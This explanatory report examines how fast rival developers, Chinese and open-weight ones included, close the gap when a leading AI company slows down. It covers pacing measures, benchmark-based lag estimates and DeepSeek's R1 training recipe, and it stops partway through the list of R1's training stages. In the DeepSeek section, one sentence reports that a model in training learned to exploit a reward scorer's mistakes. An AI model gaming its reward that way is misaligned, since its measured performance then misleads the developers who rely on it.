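# How quickly rival AI developers catch up when the leader slows down

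## What does it mean to be months ahead in AI, and in what ways can a leader slow down?

A few companies, most of them American, build the most capable AI models, and rivals usually match each new model within months. Some of those rivals let anyone download their models. A company that slows down to make its models safer gives its rivals time to catch up. In November 2026, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, announced that the company had delayed its next large training run by at least six weeks. Amodei called this "very substantial" in a race where American companies "are rarely more than a few months apart", as Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. How much a rival could gain in six weeks depends on what the leader stops doing and how much the rival's progress relies on the leader's.

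### How a frontier model is made

The frontier is the highest level of capability that any AI model has reached by a given date. A developer gets a model to the frontier in stages that overlap a good deal. Every stage requires compute, the computing power used to train, test and run AI models.

The work starts with experiments. Researchers train many smaller models to learn which methods and data deserve a full-sized run, and they discard most of these models. Most of the research money goes to this stage. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research compute in 2024, and that only about 10% of it paid for the final training of models the company released. For two smaller Chinese developers, Z.ai and MiniMax, they estimate 12% and 23%. These estimates have wide margins and measure spending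 rather than calculations. The final run's share of calculations is probably higher, because experiments use chips less efficiently than a big final run does, but most of the effort still comes before that run.

The next stage, usually the largest, is pretraining, in which the model learns to predict text and other data. GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, took 90 to 100 days to train, according to *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* (Lee, 2025). The research organisation Epoch AI estimates that the training time of the largest language models has grown by a factor of about 1.4 a year since 2020. It should stop growing at around nine months, because a developer planning a longer run would do better to start later with better chips and methods. Meanwhile, old levels of capability become easier to reach again. Lee calculated that by December 2025 a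 single Microsoft data centre could have done about 70 GPT-4-sized runs in the time the original took.

After pretraining, developers refine the model in several shorter stages called post-training. The most important is reinforcement learning, in which the model tries tasks and the training process rewards success. Leading companies seldom publish a timetable, but *Olmo 3* (2025) gives one for a much smaller model with openly documented training. About 56 days passed from the start of training to the evaluation of the finished model, with 47 spent on pretraining and 9 on post-training. The team then continued its best reinforcement learning run for another 21 days on about a fifth of the chips, and released the improved model as a new version. The timetable doesn't include the research needed to develop the training method.

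A developer that postpones pretraining a new model can still improve its current one for weeks. This has become more important because capability gains increasingly come from post-training and from extra compute at the time of use, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026).

Testing partly overlaps with training. OpenAI began recruiting outside experts to test GPT-4 about seven months before its launch in March 2023. According to *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, outside testers had roughly two and a half months with GPT-4o before its launch in 2024, and they worked on snapshots taken while the model was still in training.

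Before or alongside its release, the developer also uses the model internally to write code and help run the next round of experiments. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimated in autumn 2026 that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. Its researchers attributed much of the acceleration to help from AI itself, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). A finished model can therefore extend its developer's lead before it is released.

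Release comes last. Only then does the model count towards the public frontier, the highest level that any released model has reached.

### Lag and capability gap

The leader is the developer or country with the most advanced model. A fast follower is a developer that reaches the leader's level soon after the leader has shown that it is possible. People describe the gap between them in two ways that are easy to confuse.

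Suppose two developers test their models on the same benchmark every month, and both gain 3 points a month. The leader scores 100 in January, and the follower reaches 100 in June. The lag is the time between the leader reaching a score and the follower reaching it, which here is five months. The capability gap is the difference between their scores on a single date. In June the leader scores 115, so the gap is 15 points. On a graph of score against time, the lag is the horizontal distance between the two lines and the gap is the vertical distance.

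The gap in points that corresponds to a given lag in months depends on how fast the developers improve. If both came to gain 6 points a month and the follower stayed five months behind, the gap would double to 30 points. A headline about a widening gap therefore may not mean that the follower has fallen further behind in time.

If the leader in the example stops for six weeks in June and July while the follower continues at 3 points a month, the gap falls from 15 points to 10.5. When the leader resumes at its old speed, the follower reaches each new level three and a half months later instead of five, so each week of the pause shortens the lead by one week.

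That is the simplest answer to the question about Anthropic, but it rests on two doubtful assumptions: that the leader's progress really stops, and that the follower's progress does not depend on the leader's.

### Three kinds of follower

The nearest rival of a leading American AI company is another American company. They buy similar numbers of the same kinds of chips and recruit from the same pool of researchers, so a few months is about the most that separates them.

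Chinese developers, such as DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba and Z.ai, are usually further back. In the announcement of the delay, Amodei said that American models rarely lead Chinese ones by more than 6 to 12 months (quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, StanislavKrym, 2026). This is a chief executive's estimate, and it differs from some measured lags. The difference in resources is large. According to Denain and Wu, MiniMax spent $141 million on research compute over a year in 2024 and 2025, compared with about $5 billion for OpenAI in 2024.

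The remaining group is developers of open-weight models, whose learned parameters anyone can download and run. A developer cannot recall such a model once it is released, and users can strip out its safeguards more easily than those of a model that stays on a company's servers. For someone worried about misuse, when an open-weight model reaches a dangerous level may therefore matter more than when a second American company does. Epoch AI put the average lag of the best open-weight models behind the best closed ones at four months in the first part of 2026, with a capability gap of 8 points on its index of many benchmarks.

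Chinese models and open-weight models only partly overlap, though people often treat them as a single follower because most of the strongest open-weight models are Chinese. OpenAI and Google have published open-weight models (gpt-oss-120b and the Gemma series), and Alibaba has kept some of its best Qwen models closed. If the best Chinese developer has stopped publishing its weights, measuring the lag of the best open-weight model can make that developer look further behind than it is.

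A company with a small fraction of the leader's money can stay within months of it, perhaps largely because knowing which ideas worked lets it skip many of those that failed. Economists use the term spillover for knowledge that reaches rivals without their paying for the research, through papers, released models, hiring or talk. The most direct form is distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. Knowing that something can be done also helps, since the follower can then direct its effort there.

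Denain and Wu looked for signs of this in the companies' accounts. Companies that learn from the frontier should need fewer experiments, so final training runs should take up a larger share of their research compute. That share was 23% at MiniMax and 10% at OpenAI, which fits the prediction, but Z.ai's 12% was close to OpenAI's figure. With three companies in the sample, they judged the evidence inconclusive.

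### Ways of slowing down

"Slowing down" can mean at least four things, and they differ in how much of the leader's own progress they stop.

A release hold keeps a finished model from the public while development continues. It does not slow the leader's progress, because staff can still use the model, study it and build its successor. But it hides that progress, so rivals' released models seem to catch up with the leader even though the true lag has not changed. The hold might even lengthen the lag, since rivals cannot distil from a model they cannot access. The leader loses sales, and society may be harmed too. *Beware delaying public deployment* warns that when the gap between internal and public models is wide, AI can advance faster than the public can understand and react to it, and the most powerful AI stays in few hands.

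Limits on internal use restrict how much a company's existing models can help build the next ones. *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (elifland and romeo, LessWrong, 2026) distinguishes two forms. Under a deployment lag, a company may use a model for AI research only once it is a set number of months old. Under a freeze, it may not use any model above a chosen level of capability for AI research. Anthropic has adopted a mild version, a 14-day wait before a new frontier model may help with capabilities research, and Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) floated nine months in *How to pace the US frontier*. Such a rule stops only the part of the leader's progress that comes from using the newest models. That part was close to zero a few years ago, but the rule slows the leader more as models do more of the research.

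A training pause stops or postpones the training of a new model. It is the most drastic step for that model, but if it covers only the large pretraining run, experiments continue, and they use most of the research compute. The developer can also use the chips freed by the postponed run for reinforcement learning on an existing model. Amodei acknowledged in a footnote that Anthropic's smaller-scale research was continuing and would make up "some (but far from all) of the delay" (Rojas, 2026, *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*).

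How much of the delay it would make up is in dispute. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, ran Anthropic's measures through the group's model of AI progress. Lifland (2026), *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimates that the six-week postponement would delay dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. If Anthropic kept up the 14-day wait as AI took over the research, that would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all office work by about four. These estimates come from a speculative model, and Lifland thinks the figure for the postponement is somewhat too low. Part of the disagreement is that Amodei was talking about when one training run starts, while Lifland was asking when a given level of capability arrives. A run that starts late can use whatever the researchers have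 learned in the meantime.

The remaining option is to slow all research by moving compute or people away from it. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, illustrate this with a company that cuts capabilities research from 64% of its compute to 19% and uses most of the difference to serve customers. They roughly estimate that capping that share at 15% from January 2027 would delay an "intelligence explosion", a burst of progress in which AI systems rapidly improve their successors, by a year. At the extreme, Lifland and colleagues suggest that a government could halt progress for a time by requiring companies to spend all their compute on outside customers. Cuts of this kind do the most to stop the leader's own progress because they also limit experiments, which a training pause doesn't. They are also hard to check, and Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*,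 thinks that limits on compute would be fairly easy to game.

A company can combine these measures, and Anthropic's announcement included some of each. Rojas lists a pause in general releases, restricted internal use of one model, the 14-day wait and the postponed pretraining. The company was also moving more than 100 technical staff to safety and security work.

Amodei calls the policy as a whole "pacing", which means deliberately running frontier development below its maximum speed. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) explicitly states that this does not mean halting model training. Leicht similarly distinguishes pacing from a pause, which halts progress and resumes it later, perhaps from a worse position. Pacing instead sets the speed according to how well safeguards and institutions are keeping up.

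### What the lead is for

A lead gives a developer that cares about safety time to test its models and secure them against theft while rivals catch up. A company that is three months ahead can use about three months for this work before a rival's model, trained to the rival's standards, becomes the most advanced. Amodei argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that a leading company's good practices influence other companies more than a follower's do, but he concedes that being ahead also speeds up the whole field.

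Amodei wrote in September that "even an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk. Lifland believes that many years are necessary. No American company leads its nearest American rival by a year, and by Amodei's own figures the United States as a whole seldom leads China by more than a year. A single company's lead is therefore too short to provide the extra time either describes, which is why both want governments involved.

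However, each week of slowing down may shrink the lead by less than the invented example suggests. Lifland and colleagues point out that if American companies slowed down, Chinese ones would have weaker models to distil from and less advanced methods to steal. If followers depend heavily on the leader, they slow down when it does. But a follower five months behind still has five months of the leader's existing work to learn from, which it would not exhaust during a six-week halt.

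## How far behind are the followers, and how far can the numbers be trusted?

The five-month lag in the last section's example was made up. Measured lags of real followers run from about two months to fourteen, and estimates for a single model can differ widely. In spring 2026, DeepSeek's published test results for its V4 Pro model implied that it was about two months behind the best American models, while US government testers put it eight months behind. Estimates differ this much mostly because they use different tests and count the months differently.

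### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

Researchers compare models with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks scored as a percentage. A single benchmark can separate leaders from followers for only a year or two, because at first every model fails nearly all of the tasks, and later every good model passes nearly all of them. Researchers therefore have to combine several benchmarks to compare a model from 2023 with one from 2026.

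The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) sets out the method, which resembles one used in educational testing to compare students who sat different exams. If enough students sat both exams, examiners can work out which was harder and place everyone on one scale. The ECI treats models as the students and benchmarks as the exams.

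Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the equation. Each model has a capability C. Each benchmark has a difficulty D and a slope α. The model's expected score on the benchmark is

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The slope determines how quickly the score moves away from 50% as capability rises or falls. Two benchmarks in the index, WeirdML (unusual machine-learning programming tasks) and ARC-AGI (abstract puzzles), have the same difficulty of 145.4 but slopes of 0.08 and 0.21. A model that improves from 140 to 150 on the ECI should go from 39% to 59% on WeirdML and from 25% to 72% on ARC-AGI. So ARC-AGI distinguishes better between models near that level but is of little use for comparing models far above or below it.

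A statistical program estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together, looking for values that fit every score. It uses only the scores, not when a model came out, who made it or how much compute it needed. A model needs at least four scores between 10% and 90% to be included in the index. Epoch AI then sets the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) is at 130 and GPT-5 (August 2025) is at 150.

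Only differences between ECI scores are meaningful. According to Epoch AI's *FAQ*, a gain of 5 points corresponded to roughly a doubling of METR's time horizon when the index launched. The time horizon is the length of task, measured in human working time, that a model can complete with a 50% success rate. On that conversion, a follower 8 points behind the leader can handle tasks about a third as long.

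Epoch AI calculated in 2026 that the highest score had risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models. These models work through a problem in writing before they answer. The best models without this ability had gained about 6 points a year.

Published scores also shift, because each new result changes the fit for every model. In the data behind Epoch AI's May 2026 estimate, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro scored 159.35 and Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K2.6 scored 151.60, a gap of 7.75 points. In the September data, which included more results, the same two models scored 161.71 and 151.00, a gap of nearly 11 points. The index is therefore not precise enough to measure gaps to the nearest point.

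### From scores to months

The public frontier rises only when a developer releases a better model, so it moves in steps. A follower's score usually falls between two steps, so the estimated lag depends on which step the researcher counts from.

Kimi K2.6 shows how the estimated lag depends on where the count starts. On April 23, 2026, three days after its release, it scored above GPT-5 Pro (October 7, 2025, about 150) and below Google's Gemini 3 Pro (November 18, 2025, 153.45). Its lag was 6.5 months counting from the release of GPT-5 Pro, the last frontier model it had beaten, and 5.1 months counting from the release of Gemini 3 Pro, when the frontier passed its level. A researcher who allows for error in the scores might treat Kimi K2.6 as level with Gemini 3 Pro. The count would then start on December 11, 2025, when GPT-5.2 Pro came out, and the lag would be 4.4 months.

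The four-month average for open-weight models in early 2026 uses a generous rule of this last kind. For each day from January 1 to May 28, Epoch AI took the best open-weight model and found the last date on which the leading closed model was not better by a statistically significant margin. When Epoch AI required the open model's score to be strictly higher, the average rose to six months.

An earlier estimate by Epoch AI, from October 2025, covered releases since January 2023. It measured how much later an open-weight model reached each level of the index, instead of comparing models by day. The average lag was 3.5 months, which the headline gave as three, with a 90% interval from 1.1 to 5.3. The average gap was 7 points, with an interval from 0 to 14. These intervals are wide and the method has since changed, so the increase from three months to four is little evidence that open models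 fell further behind.

The lag also varies widely around the average. DeepSeek-V2 matched GPT-4 after about 14 months, but in the summer of 2024 Meta's open-weight Llama 3.1 405B was level with the best closed model until OpenAI released o1-mini that September.

The measured lag also depends on the date of measurement. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured lags on a different scale, the Progress Index of the testing firm Artificial Analysis. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on November 4, 2026. By December 3 it was 93 days behind, only because 29 days had passed. A lag grows by a day each day until the follower's next release and then drops, so a figure from release day shows the lag at its smallest.

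### Why eight points came to four months

Epoch AI reports a lag of four months and a gap of 8 points for early 2026. These figures look inconsistent, because at 14 points a year the frontier takes about seven months to climb 8 points (8 ÷ 14 × 12 = 6.9).

The generous rule accounts for about two of the three missing months, since the strict rule gives an average of six months. The rest comes from the frontier's uneven climb, as Kimi K2.6 again shows. On April 23 it was 7.75 points behind GPT-5.5 Pro, or 6.6 months at the long-run pace. But no released model had scored much above 150 until November 18, and by April 23 the top score was 159.35. The frontier had climbed about nine points in just over five months, compared with six at the long-run pace. It had therefore passed Kimi K2.6's level only 5.1 months earlier, even without any allowance for error.

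Both figures are correct, but only the gap measures how much the follower still has to improve. A follower that improves at 14 points a year will need about seven months to gain 8 points, however quickly the leader gained them. Seven months is therefore a better starting point than four for estimating when open-weight models will reach today's frontier.

The frontier jumped again in the autumn of 2026. Epoch AI's newsletter, *The Epoch Brief*, gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, released on November 9, a score of 174. The long-run trend would have put the frontier at about 168 that day, and 174 was at the top of the range Epoch AI had projected in September. The best score in early June was about 162.5, so a follower five months behind would have been 11 or 12 points short in November. That is about twice the gap that a five-month lag produces at the usual pace.

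### The measured lags

Chinese developers have trailed the leader by more than open-weight developers have in most of Epoch AI's estimates, partly because of the period covered. For each day from 2023 to December 2025, Epoch AI measured how long it had been since the leading American model was no better than the best Chinese model of that day, treating scores within one point as equal. The lag averaged 7 months and ranged from 4 to 14. The longest lag ran from GPT-4's release in March 2023 to May 2024, when a Chinese model first matched it. Every model at the frontier in those years was American.

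The estimate that DeepSeek V4 Pro is eight months behind comes from a May 2026 evaluation by government testers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). They used nine benchmarks in cybersecurity, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics, and committed to them before seeing results. They then fitted a simpler version of the ECI's equation, without slopes, to individual tasks. V4 Pro scored about the same as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released eight months earlier.

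This agrees better with the ECI than the headlines suggest. In Epoch AI's September data, V4 Pro scores 149.24, just under GPT-5's 150, and the frontier passed that level eight and a half months before V4 Pro's release. The four-month average is lower because it tracks the best open-weight model on each day, and Kimi K2.6 and Z.ai's GLM-5.1 both scored higher than V4 Pro that April. The generous rule shortens the average further.

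The gap in cybersecurity is measured separately because governments worry about who can run a model that finds and exploits software flaws. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026), from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), tested models on 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each, and in simulated company networks. On the short tasks, Z.ai's GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well as the best closed models from February. In a simulated network where a complete attack takes 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025. These results put the lag at four to seven months. The institute had measured a lag of six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025.

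The institute treats the network result as weaker evidence because it comes from few networks and a model may stall because it plans poorly, not only because it lacks hacking skill. The testers also did little to draw out the open models' best performance, so those models probably look slightly weaker than they are. CAISI also tested GLM-5.2 and judged it probably the best open-weight model on cyber tasks at its release, though significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models.

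In October 2026 a version of Epoch AI's index built from cyber benchmarks put GLM-5.3, the successor, six to seven months behind the closed frontier. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* also reports that open-weight models trailed by about seven months in an unrelated field, on a test of reasoning from photographs of half-assembled furniture.

| Source | Follower | Basis of comparison | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
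| Epoch AI, October 2025 | Best open-weight models | ECI, since January 2023 | 3.5 months on average |
| Epoch AI, data to December 2025 | Best Chinese models | ECI, since 2023 | 7 months on average, range 4 to 14 |
| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Nine benchmarks, two of them non-public | About 8 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Best open-weight models | ECI, January to May 2026 | 4 months on average (6 under the strict rule) |
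| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Cyber tasks and simulated networks | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | Cyber benchmarks | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro (best open-weight) | Artificial Analysis Progress Index | 64 days at release, 93 days on December 3 |
| Raschka, December 2026 | Amazon Ergo (best American open-weight) | Artificial Analysis Progress Index | 175 days at release, 177 days on December 3 |

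The leader's nearest rivals are much closer than any of these. On November 17, 2026, eight days after the release of Claude Fable 5.2, Epoch AI reported that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had roughly tied it on the ECI. Earlier lead changes took longer. In Epoch AI's September data, OpenAI passed Google's Gemini 3 Pro after 23 days and Anthropic passed it after 79. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 then overtook GPT-5.5 Pro after 47 days.

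Other large American companies were further back. By mid-August 2026, the best scores of Google, xAI and Meta were 157.1, 156.2 and 155.2, levels the frontier had passed five to six months before. Moonshot's Kimi K3, from July, scored 157.3. These differences are smaller than the error in the scores, and Google's entry was one of its smaller Flash models, so Kimi K3 may not really have been ahead. Still, the three American companies had no clear lead over the best Chinese developer. If Anthropic or OpenAI slowed down alone, the other would benefit first, within weeks, while everyone else would need months to catch up with either.

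### Public tests, private tests and the choice of tasks

Anyone can read the questions in a public benchmark. A developer can train on them by accident, because they appear in text from the web, or can deliberately build practice tasks that resemble them. Private benchmarks keep their questions secret.

A 2026 analysis of 17 benchmarks found that open models were four to six months behind closed ones on the nine public benchmarks and eight to ten months behind on the eight private ones. The analysts set score thresholds, five percentage points apart for most benchmarks, and measured the time between the first closed model and the first open model to cross each one. This gave them about 110 measurements. Epoch AI accepts that its own estimate of the lag may be too low, because open-weight developers plausibly work harder to score well on public benchmarks.

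CAISI's results for DeepSeek V4 Pro fit the pattern. On GPQA Diamond, a public set of graduate-level science questions, V4 Pro scored 90% and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 91%. V4 Pro was slightly ahead on three sets of mathematics competition problems. But it fell well behind on the two non-public benchmarks, scoring 46% against 63% on abstract puzzles and 44% against 60% on PortBench, which tests rewriting command-line programs in another programming language. Secrecy probably explains only part of this gap. Rewriting a program is longer and messier than solving a competition problem, and V4 Pro also trailed on hacking challenges drawn from a public training platform, where it scored 32% against 46%.

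Private benchmarks can also exaggerate the lag. To keep their questions secret, testers often run Chinese open-weight models through outside hosting companies that promise not to store data, and faulty set-ups at those companies can lower the scores. Some private questions may also have reached the developers of closed models. Strong public scores, meanwhile, can reflect real ability. GLM-5.3 matched the leading public American models in August 2026 despite its small size, and according to Interconnects' *GLM-5.3*, the simplest explanation is that Z.ai is very good at its work.

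The mixture of tasks matters as much as their secrecy. For example, the lag of Kimi K3, from July 2026, differed widely between scales. It beat Claude Opus 4.8, a model seven weeks older, on 30 of 35 benchmarks that Moonshot itself chose. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the pseudonymous analyst scaling01 (2026) estimated a lag of 1.2 to 1.6 months on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index and 4.4 to 5.3 months on the ECI. Raschka found a lag of 95 days on Artificial Analysis's other scale, the Progress Index, when the weights came out. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, Kimi K3 was still behind GPT-5.2 Pro, which was seven months old.

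According to scaling01, short programming problems and agent tasks, in which the model uses software to carry out a job, make up 58% of the Intelligence Index. Unlike the ECI, the index also doesn't account for how hard each benchmark is. scaling01 therefore considers the ECI the better guide to general ability and the Intelligence Index the better guide to everyday usefulness. Neither seems to be a good guide to a particular danger, which requires tests like the UK institute's.

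The same choices determine whether followers appear to be gaining. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) divides the history into three eras, each with its own benchmarks, and finds that with each new era, open models took half as long to match the closed model that began it. The time fell from 8.5 months in the era of reasoning models to 4.8 months in the era of agents, when Kimi K2.6 passed Claude Opus 4.5. But GPT-5.2 came out within weeks of Opus 4.5 and did better on the same tests, and no open model matched it for six months. If GPT-5.2 is used as the starting point for the era of agents, the time fell by less than a third.

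The UK institute's cyber results also point to a shrinking lag. But in the 17-benchmark analysis, the lag was shortest in January 2025, around the release of DeepSeek-R1, and has been longer since on both public and private tests. Epoch AI's averages have barely changed. Together, these results do not establish a trend in either direction.

### Leads that are still open

All the lags in the table are backward-looking, meaning they measure how long ago the leader was at the follower's present level. A forward-looking lag, the time the follower will take to reach the leader's present level, is more useful for deciding whether a leader can slow down without losing its lead, but nobody can measure it until the follower gets there.

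Backward-looking lags therefore leave out every lead that is still open. When Epoch AI calculated its seven-month average for Chinese models, with data to December 2025, no Chinese model had yet passed OpenAI's o3, from April 2025. o3's lead was already eight months long and still growing, but the average excluded it because the calculation only looked back from scores that Chinese models had reached. Kimi K2.5 passed o3 in late January 2026, after more than nine months.

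A lead that no follower has closed yet might end soon or last much longer than usual. In July, the UK's AISI reported that GLM-5.2 had caught up with the leading cyber abilities of February 2026. But two closed models released in April, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, had since made some of the largest jumps AISI had ever seen. AISI warned that it could not predict from this result whether open-weight models would repeat those jumps.

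Forecasts can estimate lags that can't be measured yet, though with a good deal of uncertainty. In July 2026, scaling01 estimated Mythos Preview's ECI score at about 161 by converting a score from Anthropic's own version of the index, then extended the Chinese trend to that level. The trend reaches it in March 2027, 11 months after Anthropic announced the model, with a 90% range of roughly 9 to 14 months. The steeper individual trends of Moonshot and Z.ai reach it in late December 2026, 8.6 and 8.8 months after the announcement. The backward-looking lag for Kimi K3 on the same index was only about five months.

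Later events suggest the forecast may have been too long. Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights came out on November 4, matched Claude Fable 5.1 on the Progress Index, which put it ahead of Claude Fable 5. According to scaling01, Claude Fable 5 is about equal to Mythos Preview. If that holds on the Progress Index, a Chinese developer reached Mythos Preview's level within seven months of the announcement. But the comparison mixes two scales, and Kimi K3 had looked closer to the frontier on the Progress Index than on the ECI.

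### Models that outsiders cannot test

All the lags so far are between released models. A leading developer has usually finished a better model than the one it sells, so these lags tend to understate its lead.

This unreleased lead can last several months. GPT-4 finished training 218 days before its release in March 2023, according to Cloutier and colleagues. They assume that Mythos finished training in mid-February 2026, 114 days before the general release of Claude Fable 5 on June 9. The mid-February date is a guess, but Anthropic's documentation supports a date close to it. As scaling01 notes, Anthropic's staff had access to Mythos Preview from February 24, which was 42 days before the announcement and 105 days before Fable 5's release.

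It is harder to estimate how much capability those days represent. If scaling01's estimate of 161 is right, Anthropic's staff had a model at that level in late February, two months before the public frontier reached it with the release of GPT-5.5 Pro on April 23. The estimate could be off by several points. The version that staff used in February may also have differed from the one Anthropic later described, and nobody outside OpenAI knows how long its staff had been using GPT-5.5 Pro before its release.

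Followers hold models back too, which has the opposite effect and lengthens the public lag. The true lag between two developers is the public lag, plus the time the leader held its model, minus the time the follower held its own. Suppose the public lag is four months and the leader held its model for three and a half months. If the follower releases its model one month after finishing it, the true lag is six and a half months. If the follower waits as long as the leader did, the true lag is four months, the same as the public lag.

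So the correction depends on how much longer leaders wait than followers do, and the evidence on that is thin. According to scaling01, American companies test their models for safety much more thoroughly than Chinese companies do, which could add another month to the American lead. Only the last part of Chinese developers' wait is visible. Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on July 16, 2026, and promised the weights for the end of the month. Measuring lags by when the weights are published, as Raschka does, adds those two weeks to Moonshot's lag, although the company already had the model.

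## How did DeepSeek match OpenAI's o1 within months?

DeepSeek's R1 came out about four months after OpenAI's o1-preview, the first reasoning model. This is the catch-up that outsiders can follow most closely, because DeepSeek published R1's weights and a detailed account of how it trained the model. It later expanded that account for peer review in the journal *Nature*.

### From o1-preview to R1

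OpenAI released o1-preview on September 12, 2024, describing it as an early version of a model called o1 (*Learning to reason with LLMs*, 2024). On November 20, 69 days later, DeepSeek put its own reasoning model, R1-Lite-Preview, on its chat site. DeepSeek (2024) claimed "o1-preview-level performance" on two mathematics benchmarks. According to *Reasoning Revealed*, R1-Lite-Preview scored higher than o1-preview on both, with 52.5% against 44.6% on AIME, an American competition for high-school students, and 91.6% against 85.5% on MATH, another set of competition problems.

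OpenAI released the full o1 on December 5. Later that month DeepSeek released V3, a language model without long reasoning, and on January 20, 2025, it released R1 with open weights.

R1 came out 130 days after o1-preview and 46 days after the full o1. Which lag applies depends on which of the two R1 matched, and that varies by test. Raschka also puts the lag at 130 days, because R1 scored no higher on the Progress Index than the best closed model of September 12. On the mathematics and programming tests in DeepSeek's paper, however, R1 was about level with the version of o1 dated December 17, 34 days before R1's release.

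### What o1 gave away

OpenAI disclosed that it had used large-scale reinforcement learning to teach o1 to make good use of its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering. It also said that o1 kept improving with more of this training and with more time to reason about each question (quoted in Willison, *Notes on OpenAI's new o1 chain-of-thought models*). Rivals now knew that the approach worked and that using more compute would improve the results.

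OpenAI did not explain what it had rewarded in training or how, and it showed users only a summary of o1's reasoning, as The Decoder's *First open source alternative to OpenAI's o1 comes from China* noted. Hiding the reasoning also makes it harder to distil, and Amodei told ChinaTalk, a newsletter and podcast, that some companies hide it for that reason.

DeepSeek therefore had to find a working method itself, and some of its attempts failed. *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes two of the failures. DeepSeek tried training a second model to score each step of the reasoning, but it was hard to define a step or judge whether it was correct, and the model in training learned to exploit the scorer's mistakes. It also tried a form of tree search like the one in AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go-playing program, but text offers far more possible continuations than a board game,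 and the search got stuck. Reinforcement learning on two small models, with 7 billion and 16 billion parameters, brought no meaningful gain on AIME. The gains appeared only with models of 32 billion or more.

DeepSeek already had much of the method that worked. Its researchers had published their reinforcement learning algorithm early in 2024, before o1 came out. Sixty-nine days is very little time to build a reasoning model from scratch, so DeepSeek was probably already using reinforcement learning on mathematics when o1-preview appeared. In that case, DeepSeek would have learned from o1 that a line of work it had already begun was worth much more effort. If OpenAI had held o1 back, R1 might have come later, but perhaps not by much.

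### The training recipe

DeepSeek built R1 from V3-Base, the pretrained version of V3. V3-Base has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for each token, or word fragment. DeepSeek pretrained it on 14.8 trillion tokens.

The researchers first trained V3-Base by reinforcement learning alone to make an experimental model, R1-Zero. They gave it problems in mathematics, programming, science and logic whose answers a program could check. For mathematics, the program compared the final answer with the known one and gave a reward of 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. For programming, it ran the code on test cases. A second reward encouraged the model to put its reasoning and answer in separate marked sections. Nobody showed the model how to reason or scored the reasoning itself.

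The algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), turns these rewards into changes to the model. For each problem, the model writes a group of 16 answers. The algorithm then gives each answer an "advantage", which measures how much better it did than the rest of its group:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

Suppose 4 of the 16 answers are right, and ignore the reward for format. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433. Each right answer has an advantage of (1 − 0.25) / 0.433 = 1.73, and each wrong one has (0 − 0.25) / 0.433 = −0.58. The algorithm adjusts the parameters to make the tokens in the right answers more likely and those in the wrong answers less likely. It limits the size of each adjustment and penalises the model for moving too far from a recent copy of itself. If 12 of the 16 answers are right, each right answer has an advantage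 of only 0.58, so a right answer to a hard problem changes the model more than a right answer to an easy one.

PPO, the older standard algorithm, estimates advantages using a second model that predicts the reward and is usually about as large as the model being trained. GRPO doesn't need this second model, which saves memory and compute. In a test on a 16-billion-parameter model, PPO at its usual settings did considerably worse than GRPO, but after careful tuning it did nearly as well. GRPO therefore made the training cheaper and easier, but it was probably not essential.

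DeepSeek needed a good starting model, because if all 16 answers to a problem are wrong, they all receive the same reward and the model learns nothing from that problem. Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist who reviewed the paper for *Nature*, made this point in Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek's AI models*. A model that solves a problem on 15% of attempts has a 93% chance of at least one success in 16 tries, but a model that solves it on 1% of attempts has only a 15% chance.

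DeepSeek's V3-Base model was good enough to train into a reasoning model, R1-Zero, through reinforcement learning. R1-Zero's score on the AIME math exam rose from 15.6% to 77.9% over 10,400 training steps, each with 32 problems and 512 answers. Its answers also grew much longer, although nobody had told it to write more. These results were independent evidence for what OpenAI had reported about o1.

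R1-Zero was a poor product, however. It mixed English and Chinese in its reasoning, was hard to read, and did badly at writing and general questions. To make R1, DeepSeek went back to V3-Base and trained it in four stages:

1. The researchers fine-tuned it on a few thousand examples of readable reasoning. They had taken correct solutions from R1-Zero, rewritten them with V3's help, and had people check them.
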